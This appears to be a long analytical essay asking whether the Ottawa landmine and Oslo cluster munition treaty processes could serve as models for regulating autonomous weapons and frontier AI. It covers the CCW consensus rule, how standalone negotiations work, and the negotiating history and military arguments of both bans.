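# Whether the Ottawa and Oslo disarmament processes can be replicated for AI

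## Weapons treaties, the consensus rule and what it means to leave a forum

In the Ottawa and Oslo processes, groups of willing governments negotiated treaties banning a weapon without waiting for the great powers. The Ottawa process produced the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws anti-personnel landmines, and the Oslo process produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which outlaws weapons that scatter many bomblets over a wide area. Both times, governments had first sought a ban in a Geneva forum where any one state could block a decision. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Campaigners against autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) now propose the same approach, as do some advocates of limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

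The processes are not named after the cities where negotiators adopted the treaty texts. The "Oslo process" refers to cluster munitions, but delegates adopted that treaty's text in Dublin. Negotiators adopted the text of the landmine treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), and governments signed it in Ottawa that December.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

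The Geneva forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. It is part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which obliges soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids causing unnecessary suffering. In the 1970s governments tried to turn those principles into rules on particular weapons but could not agree. The UN General Assembly then convened a separate conference, which finished the CCW on 10 October 1980. The convention entered into force in December 1983, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection.

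The CCW is a framework convention. The main treaty contains hardly any prohibitions and instead sets out how states join, meet and add to it. The prohibitions are in protocols, each in effect a small treaty with its own membership. Under the convention's text, a state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and may accept others later. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that any member may propose a protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover.

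Membership is broad where it matters militarily. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* counted 128 parties in March 2025, among them the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine. Iran, North Korea, Syria and Indonesia are outside, and Egypt and Viet Nam signed in the early 1980s but never ratified. The five protocols are these:

| Protocol | Adopted | Subject | Parties, March 2025 |
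|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Weapons that injure by fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| II | 1980, amended 1996 | Mines, booby traps and similar devices | 107 (amended version) |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | 99 |

Three of the five protocols date from the founding conference, and members have added two in the 46 years since. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023), the protocols at first covered only wars between states, but members extended them to civil wars in 1996 and 2001. In IFSH's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), Elvira Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, counts the laser protocol as the forum's only real ban on a category of weapon since 1980. Rosert also calls Protocol V weak because it makes the country where unexploded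 munitions lie responsible for clearing them, rather than whoever fired them.

### How one objection works

CCW members decide by consensus, which requires less than unanimous agreement. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026) describe consensus as the absence of formal objection. A state can therefore let a text pass while putting its reservations on record, but a single formal objection blocks any decision.

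The conference's rules of procedure never mention consensus. The relevant rule in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers delegates to Article 8 of the convention, which, as Rosert explains, requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself. Delegates adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote, and this became the precedent for later decisions. The UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that the failure to agree had created no rule and that members were free to choose another method.

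Rosert wants members to aim for consensus and fall back on a two-thirds vote. But members would have to decide on this change, and if they decide it by consensus, as they do everything else, a single objector can block it and preserve the veto. Rosert points to the quorum rule, but that rule sets how many states must be present, not how many must agree. The rules are clearer for the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons, whose mandate explicitly requires it to work and adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2025).

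In practice, a state can use its veto to block procedure as well as final texts. In March 2022 the expert group met for five days. Russia, whose delegates said that sanctions kept them from travelling to Geneva, refused to adopt the agenda. The group spent two days on that dispute and the other three in closed informal sessions with no procedural weight. The entire annual meeting of November 2024 was informal because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if other states restricted observers, as Varella (2024) reported for a campaign group in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

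Mandates are just as exposed to a veto. At the review conference of December 2021, most members wanted to start work on a binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. According to Human Rights Watch, the conference eventually told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Any one of the four could have forced that result alone. *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, by the campaigner Ray Acheson, describes how Russian objections on the last day also removed a mention of the harm cluster munitions do to civilians. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia would not accept even the verb "negotiate", and the members settled for "elaborate".

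Most of these accounts come from campaigners, who have an interest in showing the forum as broken, and they focus on Russia. Ebo and Prizeman add that other governments can let one delegation object for them, which makes opposition look less widespread than it is. Without Russia's veto, some of these governments might have to object openly.

Governments sometimes block a protocol they could simply decline to join, probably because a treaty also affects states that don't sign it. Once most states have outlawed a weapon, a government that uses it may damage its reputation, whether or not it signed. Disapproval this strong is called stigma, and the whole case for going ahead without the great powers depends on the claim that a treaty can create it.

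Consensus still has serious defenders. Ebo and Prizeman observe that many states believe a security treaty gets its legitimacy from being agreed without objection, and that the rule has helped to keep militarily important states in the negotiations. Rosert, though a critic, grants that states comply more readily with rules they accepted, and adds that opponents gradually shift their positions over years of argument. That effect weakens if the supporters of a ban leave to talk among themselves.

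### What a vote changes

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008) set out the usual alternative to consensus. Delegates first make their best efforts to reach general agreement. If those efforts fail on a matter of substance, the president may put it to a vote, which requires a two-thirds majority of states present and voting, not counting abstentions. If all of Dublin's 107 states voted, 72 could adopt a text and 36 could block one, whereas under consensus a single state can block it.

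On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 in favour (97 percent of the votes cast), 5 against and 9 abstaining (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. All but North Korea belong to the CCW, where, under the consensus rule, any one of them could block the negotiations.

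The landmine and cluster munition conferences never voted on substance. Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of a vote made delegations more willing to compromise. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the fact that participants already wanted a ban. Any voting rule also has limited power, because a text adopted by a two-thirds majority binds only the states that later ratify it.

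### The steps of a standalone process

States can escape the consensus rule without leaving the UN. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did the same in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. States negotiated the 2017 nuclear ban treaty under a General Assembly mandate from the start, with rules that allowed decisions by vote.

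A standalone process goes further, because willing states convene the negotiations themselves, outside any standing UN forum and under their own rules. It first needs a champion state, a government that announces the process, hosts and pays for much of it, and stakes its reputation on the result. Canada played this role for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. A core group of roughly six to twelve governments from several regions forms around the champion and divides up the conferences and the drafting. In the Oslo process, the core group controlled the draft, took comments after each conference and issued the next version itself. In UN talks, by contrast, delegations put disputed wording in square brackets and carry all the alternatives forward, including the weakest.

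The next step is a declaration, a short political text that commits governments to the goal. A government must endorse it before taking full part in the final negotiations. At Dublin, states that had not subscribed to the declaration could attend only as observers, so a government that opposed any ban had no vote and no way to reopen the question of whether there should be a treaty. Human Rights Watch counts it as an advantage that the concerns of absent military powers received less attention. This helps if the aim is a strong text, but it makes the weapon's main users less likely to accept the result.

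The declaration also sets a deadline. The Ottawa process took 14 months from Canada's challenge to the signing ceremony, and the Oslo process took 15 months from its first conference to an adopted text. With a deadline, the champion can hold the others to a date, and opponents no longer benefit from delay. The voting rule, which requires a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, has its effect at the last conference.

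Throughout both processes, campaigners spoke in debates, criticised drafts and lobbied delegations. Human Rights Watch describes their standing in the cluster munition talks as almost equal to that of states. The contrast with the CCW is smaller in the written rules. The Dublin rules made the campaigners' coalition an observer, and smaller committees generally met in private, as they do in the CCW. But the coalition had its place by right, in the same clause as the Red Cross, whereas under the CCW's draft rules non-governmental organisations could speak in plenary only if the presiding officer invited them and the meeting approved.

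This list of steps comes largely from organisations that campaigned for the treaties and want to use the same approach again. Human Rights Watch derives its version from three processes, all of which ended in a treaty. Without a failed attempt for comparison, we cannot tell which steps helped produce the treaties and which were incidental.

### Norm entrepreneurs and the one-third threshold

Political scientists call those who start such efforts norm entrepreneurs, meaning people, groups or states that promote a new standard of conduct. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, include campaign organisations, victims, expert communities and governments among them. They write that successful norm entrepreneurs raise awareness, frame the problem in simple and emotive terms, put pressure on governments, and choose a favourable forum for negotiation. If the forum is unfavourable,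 norm entrepreneurs can try to reform it, as Rosert suggests for the CCW, or move to another, as they do when they start a standalone process.

The standard account of what happens next is Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. At first, norm entrepreneurs must win over governments one by one. After a tipping point, other states adopt the norm quickly, often with little pressure at home, because they want to count as respectable members of international society. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of all states, which today means roughly 65. They had observed this pattern but acknowledged that nobody had a theory to explain it. They also said that it matters which states adopt the norm, a condition campaigners tend to quote less often. Some states are critical, in the sense that the norm's purpose suffers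 without them.

The condition has mattered. By late 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties and the Convention on Cluster Munitions had 110, both far more than a third of all states, but the three strongest military powers had still not joined either treaty.

### Three meanings of "replicate"

Whether states can replicate the Ottawa and Oslo processes for AI therefore depends on what they want to replicate. In the weakest sense, replication means following the same procedure: a government announces a process, like-minded states sign a declaration, and they negotiate by a deadline under a voting rule. No outsider can forbid this, but it requires a government willing to lead and enough others willing to follow.

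Obtaining a treaty is harder. The participants have to agree on exactly what to ban, adopt a text, and ratify it in large enough numbers for it to have a practical effect. A process can run on schedule and still produce a treaty with definitions so loose, or so few members, that little changes.

The most demanding sense concerns whether the strongest states, inside the treaty or out, stop using, making or selling what it bans. This is also the hardest to establish, because a government may give up a weapon for military or budgetary reasons unrelated to the treaty. The strongest states' conduct may also depend on the kind of rule. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that broad majorities can plausibly endorse norms of humanitarian law without every power's support, but that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that possess them. The nuclear ban treaty shows how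 widely the senses can diverge. Its supporters had a working procedure and adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

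## Landmines: the Ottawa process, 1996 to 1997

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on it or catches a tripwire. In the 1990s more than 100 governments probably held such mines, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009), and almost every army treated them as standard equipment. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty giving them up, although fourteen months earlier even the governments most sympathetic to a ban had set no date for signing one.

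### Hospital data and the founding of the campaign

Doctors and aid workers supplied the first evidence. Rosert and Sauer recount that the ICRC, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published casualty data from field hospitals, revealing a problem whose size and spread nobody had known. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study of the weapon's military value, gives amputee rates of about one person in 236 in Cambodia, one in 470 in Angola and one in 650 in Somalia, compared with one in 22,000 in the United States, which has no mine problem. It also gives a toll of some 2,000 people killed or injured by mines each month. Hospital records probably understated the toll, since the UN estimated that only about half of the victims lived long enough to reach a hospital.

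Mines also did harm without exploding. In Mozambique, about 10,000 people deserted the village of Mapulenge for four years because it was said to be heavily mined. A clearance team worked there for three months and found four mines. Removing a $3 mine cost between $200 and $1,000. UN teams cleared about 85,000 mines in 1994, while armies and rebels laid an estimated 2 to 5 million more.

Some of the campaign's claims were open to challenge. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reports that Finland's delegation at the Oslo conference disputed the common statistics on how far mines had spread. Rosert and Sauer write that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary. A study from Cambodia cited by the ICRC found that soldiers made up as much as 49 percent of casualties during the fighting. The civilian share rose once refugees began to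 return.

In 1992 Human Rights Watch and several other organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which grew to more than a thousand groups. Human Rights Watch contributed money and access to officials. The ICRC, which normally relies on discreet diplomacy, joined a public campaign for the first time, and in February 1994 it called for a total ban. Campaigners exhibited photographs of amputees and published lists of the governments that supported or opposed a ban.

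### The amended protocol of 1996

At France's request, CCW members held a review conference in Vienna in autumn 1995 and Geneva in 1996 to strengthen the convention's rules on mines. Most governments did not want to give up mines or accept strict limits, usually because their defence ministries objected. The ICRC complained that many delegations simply wanted a protocol that would permit the weapons they already had.

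The amended protocol that members adopted on 3 May 1996 left anti-personnel mines legal. It distinguished between "dumb" mines, which can stay live for decades, and "smart" ones, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Its definition covered only mines "primarily" designed for a person to set off, which could exclude mines with a second purpose. Military officers whom the ICRC convened that February had already argued that smart mines would not solve the problem. The mines are dangerous until they expire, armies can lay them repeatedly in a long war, and the mechanism may fail. Civilians also stay off mined land because they cannot know which mines still work.

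Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall widespread dismay as the conference closed. Both worked for the ICRC, so they were hardly neutral, but governments also showed little enthusiasm for the result. By September 1997 only 10 had ratified the amended protocol, half the number needed for it to enter into force. The same review conference had banned blinding lasers, so the consensus rule prevented only those bans that a determined state opposed.

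### Axworthy's invitation

Canada then invited governments to a strategy conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Mines Action Canada's *Canada made history* says 75 countries attended, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention website's page *International Strategy Conference* says about 50 took part fully. The others presumably observed, since Canada reserved full participation for governments that had endorsed a draft declaration in favour of a ban. The United States was among the governments counted as "pro-ban".

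At the closing session Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the delegates to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. *The Ottawa Process*, a set of lessons for campaign groups, cites Canadian officials who recalled much criticism from the delegates, because they had agreed only to a weaker declaration. Axworthy had committed Canada to a deadline without knowing whether anyone would meet it, and later called this a risk. But the president of the ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and the ICBL immediately backed the invitation. Governments that had called for a ban in general terms now had to decide whether to sign one.

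### Drafts, regional meetings and a declaration

Canada led the process with a core group that included Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Colombia joined in early 1997. Austria wrote the treaty text and circulated three complete drafts in about six months. The main meetings were these:

| Meeting | Date | States | Business |
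|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 3–5 October 1996 | 75, about 50 as full participants | Declaration and Axworthy's invitation |
| Vienna | 12–14 February 1997 | 111 | First Austrian draft |
| Bonn | 24–25 April 1997 | 121 | Verification |
| Brussels | 24–27 June 1997 | 154, of which 97 signed the declaration | Commitment to negotiate a ban |
| Oslo | 1–18 September 1997 | 90 full participants, 32 observers | Negotiation and adoption of the text |
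| Ottawa | 3–4 December 1997 | 122 signatories | Signing |

The figures for Vienna and Brussels come from The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World* and those for Oslo from Velin. Sources differ slightly on the final number of signatories, which Human Rights Watch puts at 121.

Verification was the hardest issue among governments that already supported a ban. At Bonn, Germany presented an options paper on ways to check compliance. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* records that some delegations thought a treaty without detailed verification would not work, while others saw the treaty as a humanitarian agreement whose value lay in a clear norm. Mexico led the second group and doubted that verification was practical, since mines can be made without a large factory and are easy to smuggle and hide.

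Under the eventual compromise, a state that suspects another of a violation asks it for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. The other state has 28 days to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to a meeting of the parties, where a majority can send a fact-finding mission. The suspected state must admit the mission on 72 hours' notice, for up to 14 days. This procedure is weaker than routine inspection, but no single state can veto a mission.

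Regional meetings widened support for the process. The core group took it to a meeting in Johannesburg in May 1997. In Manila that July, the ICRC brought together military and strategic analysts from 14 Asian countries, who urged their governments to take part in the coming negotiations. The Manila meeting mattered because the campaign was weakest in Asia.

In Brussels, 97 governments signed a declaration that committed them to negotiating a ban by the end of the year. Only governments that endorsed it could participate fully at Oslo. This condition kept out declared opponents of a ban, but Japan, Kuwait, Spain, Venezuela and the United States all came as full participants even though each wanted a weaker text or doubted whether it could sign.

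The consensus rule in Geneva worked in Canada's favour. France, the United States and others wanted to take up landmines in the Conference on Disarmament, the other consensus body there. Canada publicly supported this but never proposed a date. Sources close to the Canadian government told Velin that Canada preferred those talks to stay blocked until the Ottawa text was finished. The talks did stay blocked, so governments that wanted to be seen acting on mines had only one negotiation to join.

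### Three weeks in Oslo

Jacob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador for disarmament, chaired the conference. Substantive amendments to the Austrian draft needed a two-thirds majority, a rule the organisers took from the negotiations on the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions. Rutherford points out in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* that governments at the 1899 Hague peace conference had also agreed weapons bans by majority vote, within weeks and without the support of many major powers. One of those bans covered asphyxiating gases, which armies later used on a large scale in the First World War.

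Delegations tabled at least 57 amendments, but Selebi never called a vote. He and a few appointed helpers judged where most delegations stood and moved on. The two-thirds rule still affected the outcome, because it made the Austrian draft the default. If all 90 participants had voted, a government that wanted an exception would have needed 60 votes, and 31 could have blocked it. Velin credits the African states with blocking concessions to the United States. Velin lists 26 of them, five short of a blocking minority, so they needed some help from the rest of the core group and its allies. Several of the African states, including Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world.

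The ICBL attended the conference as an observer, and at least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) had a campaigner on their delegation. Some of these campaigners negotiated the article on aid to mine victims on their governments' behalf. The treaty lets each state keep some mines for training in mine clearance, and the ICBL failed to get a fixed limit on the number.

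Many of the states with the largest stakes took no part in drafting. Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran, Egypt, Turkey, Ukraine, South Korea and Finland attended only as observers, while China, Israel, North Korea and Viet Nam are not on Velin's list. In its closing statement, Russia called the text an obstacle to a global ban because it ignored the interests of states that had not fully participated. A senior source told Velin that the treaty's definitions and loose verification amounted to telling Russia, China and India to go away.

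### What the United States wanted

The Clinton administration did not announce until 18 August 1997 that it would take full part in the process. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea. Clinton argued that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million soldiers, 27 miles from Seoul, and needed mines to slow an attack until reinforcements came. He said the mines lay in a demilitarised zone without villages and so did not cause the problem the treaty was meant to solve.

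American negotiators also wanted to protect anti-tank weapons that scatter anti-personnel mines among their anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from picking up the anti-tank mines. The draft already allowed anti-tank mines with built-in devices that explode when someone tampers with them. The United States proposed that an anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine should count as such a device. It had a point, since both serve the same purpose, and Clinton complained that the treaty permitted other countries' systems while banning the American one. But one negotiator compared the proposal to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Nobody could define "near", and a separate mine injures whoever steps on it, whether or not they touch the anti-tank mine.

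The administration also asked for a right to leave the treaty if attacked, and for a long transition period. It wanted the transition for Korea to last until 2006, Clinton's deadline for the Pentagon to find alternatives.

Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of these requests, and Japan also favoured a delay, but the majority refused. Mine-affected countries in particular wanted an immediate ban with no exceptions, and an exception for Korea would have made others hard to refuse. Venezuela, for instance, wanted to reserve a right to use mines when its territory was seriously threatened. Delegates also saw little to gain from a weaker text, which would have brought in the United States at most, because they did not expect China or Russia to sign any clear ban.

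Late in the conference the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every American request except the delay. The ICBL and the governments most committed to a ban denounced the idea. Canada was willing to consider a concession to its most powerful ally, but it no longer controlled the coalition it had assembled. On the last working day the United States withdrew rather than force a vote it knew it would lose. This is the best evidence from Oslo that a voting rule matters even if nobody votes, because under consensus the American delegation could have stayed and blocked the text.

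Delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, though they can apply for more time to clear it. The definition of these mines drops the word "primarily", and the treaty allows no reservations. States signed it in December, but it needed 40 ratifications to take effect and entered into force on 1 March 1999.

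### The military argument

The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* describes how armies use these mines to protect troops from an enemy advance or to steer the enemy into an area that defenders can fire on. Many armies also used them to stop soldiers from removing anti-tank mines by hand. In January 1994 the ICRC assembled military experts from various countries, who unanimously called mines a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. The experts blamed irregular forces for most of the harm to civilians.

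The ICRC announced its support for a ban a month later anyway. It could find no published research on whether the mines worked, so it then commissioned a study from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and former combat engineer who had advised the UN on mine clearance. Blagden used open sources to examine 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome.

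Minefields failed to stop attackers or infiltrators in several wars. Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines of all types in Kuwait, but an American division that had expected to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions did it in two. In Rhodesia, infiltrators with shovels crossed a border minefield 25 metres deep in about two hours. The army extended it to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but people still got through. In Korea, Chinese infantry attacked straight across minefields and accepted the losses. Mines also killed and injured the soldiers who had laid them, and minefields were useful only if they were constantly maintained and watched by armed soldiers.

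Eight serving and retired officers from eight countries discussed the study in Geneva in February 1996. They concluded that the humanitarian consequences of mines far outweighed their limited military value, and called for a ban. By August 1997 the ICRC had 55 endorsements from officers in 19 countries, including Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the 1991 Gulf War. But 19 of the 55 came from Peru and Slovenia, and none came from the United States, Russia, China or either Korea. The study does quote Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, who said he knew of no operational advantage from laying mines widely.

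Critics disputed both the history and the conclusion. Australia's defence minister wrote to the ICRC that Australian forces in Viet Nam had scrupulously fenced and recorded their minefields, and had cleared them before leaving. The US Army said in a 1995 briefing that anti-personnel mines saved American soldiers' lives. But a 1994 study for the Pentagon had found them much less useful than anti-tank mines, and too valuable for arms control to be worth considering only under "an especially demanding set of assumptions" about future wars.

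Rosert and Sauer go too far in writing that studies of this kind disproved the mines' military utility. Few weapons decide a war alone. A commander wants to know whether mines will reduce deaths at a particular position, and Blagden's cases can't answer that. Blagden also allowed that mines had marginal tactical value under certain demanding conditions. Two years after Canada signed the ban, Friesen (1999), in a study for its defence department, was still trying to measure how removing mines would affect land operations. Ten officers who reviewed the ICRC study in 2004 reaffirmed it, according to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, but this group, too, had been brought together by the ban's supporters.

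The study was more successful politically. Before it, defence ministries could assert that mines were essential without offering evidence, as the 1994 experts did. Once officers with combat experience publicly disagreed, a foreign minister who wanted to sign could also cite professional military opinion.

### Why governments gave up the weapon

*Reversing the Gun Sights*, a 1998 article by the political scientist Richard Price, gives the best-known explanation for the ban. Price credits campaigners with changing what governments thought acceptable, partly by attaching a new norm to one that people already held, which Price calls grafting. Campaigners argued that mines, like chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, kill indiscriminately and escape their users' control, and so deserve the same absolute prohibition. They also appealed to the existing legal duty to distinguish civilians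 from combatants. Belgium then became the first country to ban the mines at home. Others followed, and these national measures increased the pressure on other governments.

The record from Oslo supports much of Price's account. The United States and Britain tried to keep any suggestion that mines are indiscriminate by nature out of the preamble. They failed, and the preamble bases the ban partly on the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Japan's position also shifted as Price would predict. On 19 September 1997 the foreign minister, Keizo Obuchi, said that it would be contradictory for Japan to help clear mines in Cambodia and reject the treaty, although its Defense Agency held a different view and the United States had just withdrawn from the talks. Japan signed in December. Price's account does less to explain why the same arguments failed in Washington, Moscow and Delhi.

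*Legitimacy and Institutional Replacement* (Cottrell 2009) examines when states replace one international institution with another, and explains the Mine Ban Treaty by the CCW mines protocol's loss of legitimacy. The timing fits, since Axworthy issued the invitation five months after the review conference closed. But the protocol had been weak since 1980 without provoking a walkout, so its failure must have led to a new treaty only once there was an organised demand for a ban. "Replacement" is also only partly accurate, because the amended protocol survived and remains the main treaty limiting mines for the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

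Sceptics, many of them realists who explain state behaviour by power and security, think that governments gave up a weapon they hardly needed. The ICRC's study, though written to support the ban, is their best evidence. The commander of the Swedish army had also said in 1994 that anti-personnel mines were not vital to national defence. The list of absentees supports the sceptics' view too, since South Korea, Finland, India and Pakistan each had a border where they could imagine using mines. If the sceptics are right, the Ottawa method works only for weapons that armies can spare, and would do little to restrict one they are eager to acquire.

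Low military value cannot be the whole explanation. According to Blagden, the mines had been of little use since 1940, yet no government proposed to give up its stocks until campaigners had spent several years on the issue. Not all the signatories were at peace. Colombia helped steer the process during an internal war, and told the Oslo conference that the rules should bind both the government and its armed opponents. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, finds that campaigns on security questions tend to succeed where policy is uncertain and campaigners have money, allies in government and a way to recast the issue. Campaigners had helped create doubt about the mines' value, and that doubt made it easier for foreign ministries to overrule their defence ministries.

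## Cluster munitions: the Oslo process, 2006 to 2008

Cluster munitions were a harder test for the Ottawa method than landmines, because many NATO armies still wanted them. Campaigners won a treaty anyway, which suggests that they can win bans on weapons that soldiers are not ready to give up. But they had to accept concessions to allies of the United States on advanced weapons and joint operations.

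### Bomblets and duds

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets. Cluster munitions date from the Second World War, and American forces used modern versions on a large scale in Southeast Asia in the 1960s and 1970s. One French artillery shell, the Ogre, released 63 submunitions of 244 grams each over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres.

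Anyone inside the area where a cluster munition scatters its submunitions is in danger during an attack, soldier or not. Some submunitions fail to explode and lie on the ground or hang in trees until somebody disturbs them, which is why people compare them to landmines.

Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, a detailed history of the treaty, objects to comparing unexploded submunitions to mines. A mine is designed to be set off by its victim and works reliably, whereas a dud has malfunctioned and nobody can predict what will set it off. In southern Lebanon, Borrie saw an armed submunition in a field that farmers had reportedly ploughed a dozen times or more since the strike. For farmers, the result is much the same as a minefield, but clearance teams may be worse off because duds are less predictable than mines.

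Several governments proposed a ban in the 1970s in response to the use of cluster munitions in Southeast Asia, but the proposals failed (The Monitor, *Banning Cluster Munitions*). CCW talks on the subject then made little progress for a quarter of a century.

### Southern Lebanon

Israel and Hezbollah fought a 34-day war in July and August 2006. In the last three days Israeli forces fired huge numbers of submunitions into southern Lebanon, and families who came home after the ceasefire found unexploded ones in village centres, houses and orchards. By the end of September 2008 unexploded ordnance had killed or injured 261 civilians there. Submunitions caused 215 of these casualties, 20 of them fatal. Another 14 people died clearing the land. Landmine Action, a British campaign group, estimated the cost of lost harvests, clearance and casualties at $154 million to $233 million.

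Cluster munitions had caused far fewer casualties than landmines. In a worldwide survey, the aid organisation Handicap International confirmed 13,306 casualties from submunitions over several decades, almost 98 percent of them civilians. It estimated the true total at between 55,000 and 100,000. Because the toll was still smaller than that of mines, campaigners argued mainly that a ban could prevent a crisis on the same scale, since relatively few armies had used cluster munitions so far.

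The war also weakened the main technical argument for cluster munitions. Some of the Israeli stock was so old that its warranties had expired in the mid-1970s, and its failures were expected. But clearance teams also found large numbers of unexploded M-85s, a modern Israeli-made submunition designed to self-destruct if it does not explode on impact. Britain and Norway both had versions of the M-85, and their militaries had presented it as the solution to duds.

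Chris Clark, who ran the UN's clearance operation in southern Lebanon, flew to Geneva in September to show CCW delegates what the teams were finding. Most governments had barely mentioned Lebanon in the formal debate, but delegates packed the side room where Clark spoke at a lunchtime event that campaigners had organised.

### Why 25 states were enough

The CCW's third review conference opened in Geneva on 7 November 2006. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden had asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on cluster munitions. Britain drew up a rival text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, under which experts would hold one more meeting on how existing law applied to these weapons. Britain, then a member of the European Union, also publicly undercut the EU's somewhat stronger proposal on the day it appeared. The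 conference adopted the British text by consensus.

On the last day, Sweden presented a declaration on behalf of 25 states, fewer than a quarter of the CCW's members. The declaration called for an agreement to ban cluster munitions that posed serious humanitarian hazards, for example because they were unreliable or inaccurate.

Norway had been preparing for this outcome all year. Its coalition government had promised international action on cluster munitions when it took office in late 2005, and in February 2006 Belgium's parliament had shown that a NATO member could ban them at home. Norway did not co-sponsor the six-nation proposal because it did not want to be tied to a negotiation inside the CCW. Steffen Kongstad, the diplomat in charge, had learned from the Ottawa process to line up a core group and a strong campaign first. He looked for both during 2006, partly over lunches with other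 delegations in Geneva.

The day before the review conference closed, the Norwegian foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a meeting in Oslo to start work on a ban. Norway's intention was a "very un-secret plan", in Borrie's words, whereas Axworthy had surprised delegates in 1996. The guest list began with the 25 signatories of the Swedish declaration, and the organisers hoped for about 30 governments in all. They particularly wanted Britain to come because, Støre explained, its presence would make it harder to call the initiative anti-NATO.

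Borrie was close to the events in this history, which Norway paid for. In March 2006, Borrie had warned sympathetic governments that a weak mandate to keep talking would be the worst possible result, since opponents could then accuse any initiative outside the CCW of undermining its work. Several of these governments disliked the advice. Ireland and Sweden were especially nervous about harming the CCW, and the failure in November made it easier for governments like these to try something else.

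### From 49 states to 107

In February 2007, 49 governments met in Oslo, and all except Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed a declaration. The 46 supporters committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 that would prohibit "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

The declaration's wording was deliberately ambiguous. Støre's invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, which implied that others did not. The declaration dropped "those", so governments with large stocks could still hope to keep some of them and governments with none could hope for a total ban. Germany wanted to adopt its own definition at once, but Kongstad resisted. An early decision would probably have driven away either the stockpilers or the states that wanted a total ban.

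*How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) provides most of the figures for the later conferences, and the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* provides the number of signatories.

| Meeting | Date | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 22–23 February 2007 | 49 | 46 endorsed the Oslo Declaration |
| Lima | 23–25 May 2007 | 68 | Debate on a first discussion text |
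| Vienna | 5–7 December 2007 | 138 | Debate on a general ban with exceptions |
| Wellington | 18–22 February 2008 | 124 | Draft treaty sent to Dublin |
| Dublin | 19–30 May 2008 | 107 | Treaty text adopted |
| Oslo | December 2008 | 94 | Signing |

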